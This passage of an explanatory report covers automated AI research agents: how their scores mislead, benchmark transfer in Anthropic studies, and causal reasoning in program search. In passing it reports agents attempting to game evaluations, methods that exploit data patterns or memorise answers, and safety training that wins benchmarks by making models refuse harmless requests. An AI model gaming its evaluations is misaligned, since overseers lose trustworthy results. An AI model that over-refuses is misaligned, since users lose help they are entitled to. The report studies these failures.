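Here $\tilde\tau_i$ is the median correlation between function $i$'s ranking and those of the other functions, and $a_i$ is the function's age in rounds. A function that typically disagrees with the others gets no weight, and older functions count for less. The combined ranking put the barely tested program 172nd. Functions that share a mistake agree with each other, however, so this method gives them more weight. Another agent can adjust the weights to correct for this, but it runs on the same language model.

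A better ranking did not lead to a better final program. In a new search that used only the expert's formula, the agents found a program that solved the problems with 1,810 variables in a median of 68,000 steps, compared with 125,000 for the leading program from the combined score. A second search with the same formula stalled at 640 variables, so luck played a large part. A score with a known flaw can guide a search well as long as the search doesn't produce candidates that expose the flaw.

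*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, provides the strongest evidence that better scoring can be enough. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program then tested it on three to five benchmarks that the agents could not read.

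For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents optimised the geometric mean of these values, which for $k$ benchmarks is the $k$-th root of their product. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is only 20%. A method that closes 40% on all three scores 40% either way, so it ranks below the uneven method on the ordinary average but above it on the geometric mean. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were also disqualified.

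On all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved a held-out benchmark. In most cases the improvement also appeared in automated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and it carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Some of the held-out benchmarks were unused parts of a benchmark the agents had optimised, which is an easier test than a new dataset. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 methods as attempts to game the evaluation, but none of these became a reported result.

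Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

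Chen and colleagues also had agents optimise just one benchmark, to see whether the range of benchmarks mattered. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the details. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team had optimised, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that test for the same failure. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests, and each optimised a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on the others.

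The jailbreak benchmarks also gave some worse methods clearly higher scores. A model can score well on them by refusing nearly everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. The worst model answered only 6% of harmless requests. These differences were far too large to be noise, unlike those in the fire model.

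Combining more measures of safety did not remove this problem. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents optimised ten measures together. The highest-scoring submission got 48.02 and the best acceptable one got 21.61. The first was safer on nine of the ten measures, but it refused too many harmless requests, as did every submission that scored between the two. The check for excessive refusals worked because the researchers had expected this shortcut before the run began, and they could not have written one in advance for a side effect they hadn't thought of.

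A weak check can miss a side effect even when people think to test for it. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The test had only 200 prompts and would usually miss a drop of less than 11 to 13 points, so Chen and colleagues say it rules out a collapse but does not show that the models' abilities are unchanged. A larger test would help with this particular problem.

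There are also signs that, beyond some point, higher scores brought little further improvement in safety. For deception, the untrained model got 7.5 in the provoking conversations, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model got 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, so they leave open whether differences in rank within the upper half reflect differences in safety.

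### Transfer without an explanation

An earlier Anthropic study had more mixed results. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{strong}} - A_{\text{weak}}},$$

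where $A$ is the accuracy of the strong model after this training, $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $A_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat responses. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers then tried two of the best methods on mathematics and coding. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise.

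Both methods had scored well on the chat data, and those scores didn't indicate that one would fail on code. Wen and colleagues suggest that it failed because it relies heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which are much worse for code than for mathematics. If they are right, the method should fail wherever those guesses are poor, and someone could have predicted the result by checking the guesses first. But they offered this explanation after seeing the failure, and didn't test it by making the guesses better or worse on a single task.

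A new test set might not have caught such problems. In mathematics and coding, the agents found methods that exploited patterns in the data instead of solving the intended problem, and these methods also worked on test questions from different sources. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterwards. They also warn that science turns into "merely hill-climbing" if people reward only results and the methods become too hard to understand.

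Chen and colleagues' agents did optimise several benchmarks, and their methods transferred more consistently. Comparing the two studies can't show that optimising several benchmarks was the reason, because they used different agents on different problems and set different standards. Beating an untrained model on a related benchmark is easier than recovering most of a performance gap on a new kind of task. The teams that optimised a single benchmark are better evidence, because they worked on the same failures with nearly the same setup.

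The scores in both studies helped to find methods that work beyond the original test, which may be enough for someone who needs a safer model. But they don't show which part of a method produces the improvement. To find out for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues reran the search with restrictions. When the agents could use any permitted data but only ordinary training on example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing them to also train the model to match its own answer probabilities raised this to 18.7%, and with no restrictions on the method it was 26.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the agents trained the model rather than the data they chose. However, each figure comes from one search, and Chen and colleagues did not test the restricted methods on the held-out benchmark, so the comparison gives little evidence about why the winning method also worked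 there.

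## What makes an explanation causal, and why it might help

An agent can explain any score after the fact, so an explanation is only useful if an experiment could contradict it. A causal hypothesis claims that a change affects the score through a named mechanism. It also makes a prediction that would be false if a rival explanation were true. Before the experiment, the agent should also name a falsifier, a result that would count against the hypothesis.

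The notation for interventions makes this exact. Let $X$ be the setting that the agent changes from $x$ to $x'$, let $Y$ be the score, and let $M$ be the variable that supposedly carries the effect. If the whole effect runs through $M$, then

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x')] \neq E[Y \mid do(X = x)],$$

$$E[M \mid do(X = x')] \neq E[M \mid do(X = x)],$$

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x', M = m)] = E[Y \mid do(X = x, M = m)].$$

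In words, the change affects the score, it affects $M$, and it stops affecting the score once the experimenter holds $M$ fixed. An ordinary loop checks only whether the score changed. Holding $M$ fixed is more informative because anyone who credits a different mechanism would expect the score to change even then. If only part of the effect runs through $M$, holding $M$ fixed should reduce the effect without eliminating it, and the hypothesis should include a rough estimate of the reduction.

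*Searching for What Matters* (2026), which tests agents that explore data, requires each hypothesis in its benchmark to state the effect of an intervention rather than an association, precisely enough to convert into a causal graph. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that a mechanism should predict observations beyond those that suggested it and include the conditions under which it fails.

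### Guesses, patterns and stories

Suppose an agent in Karpathy's loop shortens the model's attention window, which is how far back in the text attention reaches from each token. The score, `val_bpb`, falls from 0.990 to 0.985.

Before the run, the agent may have written down a guess that a shorter window would help by lowering the score. That guess could turn out false, but every explanation of the improvement is consistent with it, so its success isn't evidence for one explanation over another.

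After many runs, the agent may notice in its log that edits to the window are usually kept. This pattern can guide the search. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, a guide based on conference talks, counts a repeatable pattern as a discovery in its own right. But the pattern doesn't explain why those edits are kept, and a confounder may be responsible for it.

After seeing the score, the agent may also write that the shorter window helped because the model saw more tokens. So far this explanation only fits the result, though it may well be true. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, a chart of 83 autoresearch experiments labels one of the 15 kept changes "halve total batch 524K→262K (more steps)". Taking more steps is only one of the ways a smaller batch can affect the score, and the score alone can't show that the extra steps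 caused the improvement.

A story becomes a hypothesis when the agent derives a prediction from it and tests the prediction on new results. For the attention window, the agent could write: "The shorter window helps only because the program runs faster and trains on more tokens, so it will do no better when both versions train on the same number of tokens." Someone who thinks the shorter window helps the model learn more from each token has to predict that it will still do better.

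### Faster training or better learning?

Say the original program gets through 400 million tokens in five minutes, and the edited one gets through 480 million. Let $L_0(m)$ and $L_1(m)$ be their scores after training on $m$ million tokens. The change in the score is then

$$L_1(480) - L_0(400) = [L_1(400) - L_0(400)] + [L_1(480) - L_1(400)].$$

The bracket that compares the two programs at 400 million tokens measures how much better the edited model learns from the same amount of text, and the other bracket measures the benefit of the extra text. Only $L_1(400)$ is missing, and measuring it takes one more run of about four minutes.

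If that run scores 0.987, better learning accounts for 0.003 of the 0.005 improvement, and speed for the rest. If it scores 0.992, the shorter window makes the model learn slightly less from each token, but the extra speed more than makes up for it. Differences this small can be luck, so the agent should repeat both versions with a few seeds. It also can't use the score from partway through the five-minute run, because the learning rate would not yet have finished its planned decline.

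Autoresearch allows this test, since the agent may edit the training loop and stop it early. But under Karpathy's rule the agent would discard the result, because a shorter training run will probably score worse than 0.985. According to AI Engineer, an experiment with a poor expected score can still be valuable if rival explanations predict different results.

The cause of the gain affects what the agent should try next. If the model learns more per token, the agent should look more closely at how the model uses context, perhaps by trying different window lengths in different layers. If the gain comes from speed, the agent should look for other slow parts of the program, or it might restore the long window and find a faster way to compute it. A gain from speed may also disappear on a different processor.

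Shen and Li (2026), in *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, measured this trade-off in language models that pass text through the same layers about 16 times. During training, the error signal can travel back through the last eight passes or only the last four. Using four is faster, which allowed 22% more updates in runs of about five hours. The table shows the average loss on test text over three seeds, where lower is better.

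| Comparison | Four passes (faster) | Eight passes (slower) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens | 3.2937 | 3.2700 |
| Same training time | 3.2523 | 3.2700 |

An agent that saw only the equal-time scores would conclude that four passes are better. The equal-token scores show that the method learns less from each token and scores higher in equal time because it processes more tokens.

This matters for longer training, because extra tokens usually help less as training goes on. Shen and Li illustrate this with a loss of the form $L_\infty + a m^{-\beta}$, where $a$ and $\beta$ are positive. Multiplying the number of tokens by $q$ lowers the loss by

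$$a\,(1 - q^{-\beta})\,m^{-\beta},$$

which shrinks as $m$ grows. If $\beta$ were 0.3, for example, the benefit of 20% more tokens would be about a third smaller in a run four times as long.

When Shen and Li trained for four times as long, the faster method's lead shrank in all four seeds they tested, and in three of them the slower method won. In three seeds with the additional runs needed to separate the effects, the benefit of extra training fell by 0.020 to 0.025, while the slower method's advantage per token fell by only 0.003 to 0.006. So a gain in learning per token can also shrink with longer training, though here it shrank less than the gain from speed.

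In a larger model, the faster method's lead fell from about 0.03 to 0.006 but did not reverse. Someone who knew the mechanism could therefore have predicted a smaller lead, but not which method would win. The wrong choice also made little difference, since keeping the faster method for the long runs raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only 0.2% to 0.3%. Shen and Li note that their longer runs also had longer learning-rate schedules, so even these experiments don't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

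Another way to rule out speed is to change the score. The NanoGPT speedrun that Prime Intellect gave its agents measures the number of training steps, rather than minutes, needed to reach a target loss, so faster code doesn't improve the score. This requires no additional runs, but it also doesn't penalize a method that makes every step much slower.

### The argument for causal agents

The most explicit argument that research agents need causal knowledge comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalEvolve*, a paper that adds a record of suspected causes to evolutionary program search. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

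1. Running a candidate is an intervention, and the score depends on a structural causal model that the agent doesn't know.
2. There are vastly more possible programs than variables in that model. An agent that learns what the variables do therefore needs far fewer runs than one that treats every program as unrelated to the others.
3. The agent sees scores from one environment, but people want programs that work in others. Two causal models can agree on every score in the test environment and disagree elsewhere.
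4. So an agent needs causal knowledge both to search efficiently and to find programs that keep working.

The claim about interventions is sound because the agent sets the program. The claims about efficiency and about other environments each depend on a theorem.

### Learning from shared features

The efficiency theorem applies to $K$ programs. Each program $p$ has a known vector $x_p$ of $d$ numerical features, which might include its window length or batch size. The vector has length at most 1. The program's average score is a weighted sum of its features, $f(p) = \langle x_p, w \rangle$, with weights $w$ that the agent doesn't know. Higher scores are better, and each run adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. There must also be $d$ basis programs that each isolate one feature.

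The agent runs every basis program $n$ times. The average score of each one estimates the weight of its feature, and these weights predict the score of every other program, with an error whose variance is at most $\sigma^2/n$. The chance that a given prediction is wrong by more than $\epsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. Adding up this chance over all $K$ programs and requiring the total to be at most $\delta$ gives

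$$T = nd = \frac{8 d \sigma^2}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2K}{\delta}$$

runs in total. The agent then picks the program with the highest predicted score. That prediction and the one for the truly best program are each off by at most $\epsilon/2$, so the choice is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best. The number of programs appears only inside a logarithm because the agent never has to run most of them.

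Now consider a learner that treats the programs as unrelated. One program might have a true score of 0 and all the others $-2\epsilon$, but any one of the others might instead have $+2\epsilon$. Only running that particular program can reveal this, so the learner has to check them all. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that it needs at least

$$T \geq (K-1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{8\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{1}{2\delta}$$

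runs. With 20 features, a 5% chance of failure and a permitted error equal to the noise ($\epsilon = \sigma$), the two formulas give:

| Programs ($K$) | Runs that suffice with known features | Minimum runs if programs are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,696 | 288 |
| 10,000 | 2,064 | 2,878 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,801 | 287,823 |

The advantage is enormous for a million programs. The theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage for a thousand, although the real advantage probably starts with fewer programs than the theorem implies, because neither formula is tight.

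However, the proof does not use causation. It works for any features whose weighted sum predicts the score. In the window example, the feature "shorter window" gets the same weight whether the model learns better or only runs faster. That weight is a causal effect, because the agent sets the window itself, but it does not identify the mechanism. An agent could therefore learn every weight perfectly and still not know which gains will persist with longer training.

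The baseline in the theorem is also very weak because it treats programs as unrelated. Karpathy's agent reads the code it edits, and evolutionary systems show the model earlier programs with their scores, so neither works that way. The theorem is good evidence for using what programs have in common, but it doesn't show that an agent with causal hypotheses will beat an ordinary search that already uses those similarities.

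The weighted sum is also a strong assumption because it ignores interactions between changes. An agent could add a feature for every pair of changes, but 20 on-or-off changes have 190 pairs, which would raise the total to 210 features and the number of runs more than tenfold. Adding a feature for every possible combination would produce about as many features as programs, which would eliminate the advantage.

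Even a small misfit can make the best options hard to find. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies a weighted sum of $d$ features that is wrong by at most $b$ for every option. In the worst case, finding an option within a small constant multiple of $b$ of the best requires examining essentially all of them, even without noise. About $4d \ln\ln d + 16$ tests are enough if the learner accepts an option that falls short of the best by just over $2b(1 + \sqrt{2d})$. With 20 features, that is 104 tests and a shortfall of nearly $15b$. A formula that predicts `val_bpb` to within 0.0005 would then only guarantee a result within about 0.007 of the best, and that gap is larger than many of the gains autoresearch finds. Most problems are probably easier than the worst case, but features seem better suited to finding a good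 region quickly than to the final tuning.

All of this assumes that someone has already found the right features. In a real loop, that may be the hardest part.

### When the test can't tell two mechanisms apart

The transfer theorem considers an agent that experiments in a test environment to find a program people will use in a target environment. Suppose there are two possible mechanisms, and each program would produce exactly the same results in the test environment under either mechanism. In the target environment, program $p_0$ is best under one mechanism and $p_1$ under the other, each beating all alternatives by at least $\Delta$. Then any agent that can experiment only in the test environment has an expected loss of at least $\Delta/2$ under one of the mechanisms, no matter how many runs it makes.

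The agent sees the same results under both mechanisms, so it chooses $p_0$ with the same probability $q$ under each. If $p_0$ is the right choice, the expected loss is at least $(1-q)\Delta$. If $p_1$ is right, the agent chooses it with probability at most $1-q$, so the expected loss is at least $q\Delta$. Since either $q$ or $1-q$ is at least $1/2$, the expected loss is at least $\Delta/2$ under at least one of the mechanisms.

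Chen, Liu and colleagues give the example of a public test in which a shortcut predicts the labels as well as the true cause does, but stops working in deployment. Milder versions of this problem are common in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that the same training process can return many models with equally good held-out scores that behave very differently in deployment. Its examples included medical imaging and predicting patients' risks from health records.

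The theorem applies to every agent, including one that reasons about causes. If the results are identical under both mechanisms, no amount of reasoning about them can reveal which mechanism is true. This weakens the theorem as an argument for causal agents in particular. It does support making a new kind of measurement, and a causal hypothesis helps by indicating which measurement to make.

Its conditions also require the full output of the evaluation, not just the score, to be identical under both explanations for every program the agent could submit. The two explanations of the shorter window fail this condition because a program that stops after 400 million tokens would score differently under each. An agent in autoresearch could therefore tell them apart without leaving the test environment, if it were willing to submit a program that doesn't improve the score. It couldn't answer a question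 about a different processor this way, since no program it submits would run on one.

An agent may also avoid the loss by choosing a third program that works well under both mechanisms. The theorem in the main text of *CausalEvolve* compares only two programs and doesn't account for this possibility, but the proof in the appendix assumes that no such program exists. Prior knowledge can also reduce how often the agent chooses wrongly. If the mechanism that favours $p_0$ is true in 90% of similar cases, an agent that knows this and always picks $p_0$ will lose at least $\Delta$ only in the other 10%.

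*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a stronger argument that causal knowledge is necessary. It proves that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof derives the model from the points at which the agent's decision would switch as the mixture of interventions varies. The closer the decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the recovered model.

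This result covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predicting a label. Choosing a training program is different because the program affects how many updates fit into five minutes, which affects the score. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with a very wide range of changes, whereas someone who wants a recipe to work in runs four times as long needs much less robustness. And an agent's causal model might exist only implicitly in its decisions. So the theorem doesn't show that asking an agent to write down explanations will make it more robust.

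### The case for plain search

Explanations take time that an agent could spend on new ideas. In the session with 83 experiments and 15 kept changes, one equal-token run for each kept change would have taken up to 75 minutes, and four runs of each, to average out the noise, up to five hours. If someone only wants the best model after five minutes of training, and trusts the score, it hardly matters whether a gain comes from speed or better learning.

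The same is true of many mathematical problems. When a program packs circles into a square, we can check whether the arrangement is valid without knowing why the search found it. The check must be exact, though. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that some packing programs use a checker that tolerates tiny overlaps, and that rankings can change under an exact one.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary search on autoresearch itself. Each method got 24 hours on one processor, with three seeds. TPE, a standard tuning algorithm that models where good settings tend to lie, adjusted 14 numerical and structural settings and reached an average `val_bpb` of 0.9768. An agent that could edit all the code reached 0.9814 with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. TPE and the Opus agent were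 effectively tied, since their results varied by about 0.002 to 0.003 between seeds.

TPE uses patterns across its trials without any causal account of them, and in this study it often learned more from past results than the language models did. Two methods that relied on Qwen to predict which settings would work ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, although the model was given the full history, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which, on about a third of the trials, Opus was given the internal state of a classical optimiser and could replace its suggestions. This suggests the language model contributed something, presumably its knowledge of how such models train.

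People had set sensible ranges for the settings, which favoured the classical methods. Models newer than Opus 4.6 may also do better. More importantly, none of the methods formed and tested causal hypotheses as a separate step, so the study shows how good plain search can be but doesn't show whether explanations would improve on it.

Simple methods also do well at searching for programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with two basic alternatives on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem for each method. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and showing the model a random selection of earlier working programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change.

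The biggest improvement came from restating a problem. On one inequality, every method had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimise and allowed more kinds of solution, and every method reached 0.3482. Understanding the problem mattered much more than the choice of search method. But people supplied that mathematical understanding, and an agent would not necessarily have found it by explaining its scores.

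Plain search did worse when the score was unreliable. Gideoni and colleagues also had automated methods design ways for a language model to answer competition maths problems. Because the scores were noisy, all the methods chose designs that did worse on new problems than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. More reliable scoring helped, even without an explanation of why one design beat another.

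Evolutionary searches also waste a lot of effort. In the runs Pelleriti and colleagues examined, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. On mathematical problems, taking one program from the middle of a run and tuning its numerical settings with a standard algorithm often matched or beat the run's final result. A list of deleted lines might prevent much of the repetition without explaining anything, but it wouldn't stop an agent from retrying a failed idea in different code.

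## Finding causes in the record of past attempts

After a night of experiments, an agent has a record of about 100 candidates and their scores, which it can search for causes without running anything new. Many agents make little use of this record. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, when a model restored a line it had deleted, it had typically deleted that line only five attempts earlier. An agent that read its record carefully could avoid such repetition, notice which kinds of change tend to fail, and guess why. But the record is unreliable evidence about causes because it comes from a search.

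### Why the record misleads

Suppose that higher scores are better, and an agent wants to know whether a feature A improves its programs. The obvious method is to compare the average score of the programs that have A with that of the programs that lack it. Let $e$ be the average effect of A on the programs that have it, $b_1$ the average score those same programs would get without A, and $b_0$ the average score of the programs that lack it. The comparison gives

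$$(b_1 + e) - b_0 = e + (b_1 - b_0).$$

If the agent had added A to programs at random, $b_1$ and $b_0$ would be equal on average, and the comparison would estimate the effect. But agents usually add new ideas to their best program so far. This makes $b_1$ larger than $b_0$, so even a useless feature can look helpful. Similarly, a feature that agents add mainly to repair failing programs can look harmful.

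Agents also often make several kinds of change at once. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, 67.4% of edits combined at least two types. Edits that added an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds of improving the score, the highest figure for any type. The library may have caused the improvement, but so may the other changes in those edits or something about the programs being edited. There were only 104 such edits, and this was the only type for which the labels assigned by a language model did not agree well with a human's.

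Another bias arises because agents abandon ideas that start badly. Take an idea with no effect at all, and let each run add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent tries the idea once, repeats it only if the first result was above average, and records the mean of its results. A bad first result stands as it is, while a second run halves a good one on average. The expected value in the record is therefore

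$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx -0.20\,\sigma,$$

and the useless idea looks slightly harmful.

Reading only the successful programs creates a different problem, because it can distort how much a feature seems to contribute. Say that features A and B each add one point, and a search tries all four combinations equally often but keeps only programs that score at least one point. The survivors with A score 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5. The survivors without A all needed B to reach the cutoff, so they score 1. Among the survivors, A therefore seems to add half a point instead of one.

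Pelleriti and colleagues traced each run's best program back to its starting point and found a median of four steps for programming contests and six for mathematics, out of 100 iterations. An agent that studied only those steps would see a few successes and almost none of the failures it needs for comparison.

Even a complete record contains only one of the many programs a model might have written at each step. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 breakthroughs and gave a model the original prompt for each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. Much of a breakthrough therefore seems to come from the point the search had reached, and the details of the winning program are partly luck. Replaying a prompt is a new experiment, though, and is possible only if the record includes the prompts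 and the evaluator as well as the scores.

### What execution traces add

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a much more detailed record. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, was asked to improve a harness, the code around a language model that controls what the model stores, looks up and is shown. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses.

The agent has a folder for every earlier candidate, containing its source code, scores and execution traces. The traces are detailed logs of what the candidate did during its evaluation, including the prompts, the model's answers and its use of tools. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues estimate about 22,000 per step for AlphaEvolve. The files are far too long to fit in one prompt, so the agent searches them with ordinary terminal commands and chooses which to open. It may build on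 any earlier candidate. In one run it opened a median of 82 files per iteration, of which 41% were source code and 40% were traces.

Traces can help with causal questions because they may record the mechanism as well as the score. If an agent believes that a change helps by keeping the model from getting stuck in a loop, it can check the traces to see whether loops became rarer. If they didn't, the explanation is wrong, even if the score rose. If they did, the explanation is more plausible, but the score might still have risen for another reason.

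Lee and colleagues tested the value of traces on a task in which a model sorts text into categories, such as criminal charges or diseases, while learning from labelled examples. All three versions of their agent could read the earlier code and scores. One could also read summaries written by a language model, and another could read the full traces. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting harnesses, and of harnesses written independently of one another, on the data used for the search.

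| What the agent could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Reading the record helped only when it included traces, and the median harness produced with traces beat the best one from every other version. Lee and colleagues conclude that the summaries lost details the agent needed. That is plausible, since whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before anyone has diagnosed the failure.

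The selected harness reached 48.6% on held-out data, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. It also had the highest average on nine datasets not used in the search.

However, the candidates in one search are not independent. If the agent finds something good early, most later candidates inherit it, which raises the median. The search with traces did surpass the final results of two rival systems within its first four evaluations. Repeating each search several times would show how often that happens.

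The comparison also varied the information the agent received, while all three versions were free to form hypotheses about their results. An agent could use traces to find and fix a bug without any theory of why one design beats another, and it could write elaborate theories from scores alone. The experiment is good evidence for keeping traces, but measuring the value of causal hypotheses would require giving two agents the same traces and having only one of them state and test explanations.

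Detailed traces also make memorisation easier. In the Quran task, for example, a failure report included the correct verses. Lee and colleagues point out that hard-coded answers are at least visible in a harness's code.

### An agent suspects a confounder

The study's best example of an agent reasoning about causes comes from a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that a model carries out in a computer terminal. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-designed harness that scored 64.4%.

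The agent first noticed that stray control markers were leaking into the model's input, and thought they were making the model loop. It removed the markers and added a way to break out of loops, but in the same edit it rewrote the prompt to tell the model to clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9%. The agent's next candidate kept the new prompt but changed how the model confirms that a task is finished, and it scored 57.8%.

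Before its third attempt, the agent compared the two failures and wrote that the bug fixes "were confounded with harmful prompt changes". It suspected the cleanup instructions made the model delete files or settings that the task still needed. It then restored the original prompt and tested only the marker and loop fixes, which scored 63.3%.

This is what a good researcher would do. The result supports the diagnosis, since removing the new prompt while keeping the fixes raised the score by 4.4 points. The fixes seem not to have helped, because the version with only the fixes still scored 1.1 points below the original.

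The evidence is thin, however. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 90 (58, 53, 52 and 57). If each candidate had 90 attempts, the version without the new prompt succeeded only four more times than the version with it, a difference of 4.4 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 7 points for independent attempts, though using the same tasks for both versions probably makes it smaller. The agent never tested the new prompt on the original harness. It also restored the whole prompt at once, so the test could not show whether the cleanup instructions or something else in the new text lowered the success rate. Later in the run, the agent cited better evidence about the cleanup instructions, a separate search in which telling the model not to clean up had apparently added 18 points.

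The next three candidates also scored below the original. The agent decided that changing the prompt or control flow was risky and that adding something would be safer. Its seventh candidate collected basic facts about the computer, such as the installed programming languages, and put them in the model's first prompt. The agent expected this to save three to five turns of exploration on tasks that depend on particular software. The candidate had the highest score in the run so far.

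Six failures in a row don't prove the agent's general rule. Most changes to a carefully tuned harness make it worse, and if the original score of 64.4% was partly lucky, even harmless changes would tend to look like failures. The explanation of the winning change has better support. The final harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks, which needed specialised tools that the model could not assume were available. On the full benchmark it scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so a lead this small could come from selection.

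### CausalEvolve

The agent in *Meta-Harness* decided when to reason about causes. CausalEvolve, which Chen and colleagues built on their theoretical argument for causal agents, makes causal reasoning a fixed part of an evolutionary search.

Before the search, a language model reads the task and writes several small functions that measure a program's output. For packing circles into a square, for example, the functions measure how densely the circles fill the square and how much their sizes vary. Chen and colleagues call these measures outcome factors. To use one, the system sorts the earlier programs by that measure, from high to low or low to high, and puts those at the top of the list in the prompt as inspiration for the next program.

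A multi-armed bandit, a method that balances trying uncertain options against using the best one so far, chooses the factor and the direction. If the new program scores $y$ and the best score so far is $v$, the choice earns a reward of

$$\max(y - \tau v,\ 0),$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If $\tau$ were 0.9, a program with 95% of the best score would still earn something. Without this allowance, nearly every reward would be zero, because new records are rare.

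Choosing inspirations by density is not the same as setting the density, because the new program may ignore the examples or copy something else from them. A factor can therefore earn high rewards without affecting the score. In one of the four test tasks, the goal is to fill a 29-by-29 matrix with 1s and −1s so that the absolute value of its determinant is as large as possible. One of the factors is the logarithm of that value, so sorting by it puts the highest-scoring programs first, as ordinary evolutionary searches often do.

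During the search, a language model also compares programs and names features of the code, such as an optimisation technique, that might explain why their scores differ. The system then estimates the average effect of each feature on the score.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small samples and hidden confounders may bias these estimates, but say that in practice the estimates only need to rank the features correctly. Confounding can also change the ranking. Suppose feature A lowers the score by 0.01 but appears only in late programs, which are otherwise 0.05 better than the rest. Feature B raises the score by 0.02 and appears evenly throughout the search. A simple comparison would estimate A's effect as a gain of 0.04 and B's as a gain of 0.02, wrongly ranking A above B.

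The most interesting part of CausalEvolve looks for surprises, such as a feature that usually goes with higher scores but goes with lower ones in some combination. A language model then proposes a new factor that might explain the reversal, and the system suggests testing it in later programs. A reversal can come from a real interaction, in which a feature helps on its own but does harm alongside another, but it can also come from a confounder or from chance. If a feature truly raises the score by half the standard deviation between programs, comparing four programs that have it with four that don't would get the sign wrong about a quarter of the time, and a language model could probably write a convincing explanation for the wrong result.

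Chen and colleagues compared CausalEvolve with ShinkaEvolve, using the same language model and three seeds per task. They also tested versions with only one kind of factor. The table shows the mean final scores, where higher is better.

| Task | ShinkaEvolve | Outcome factors only | Code features only | CausalEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
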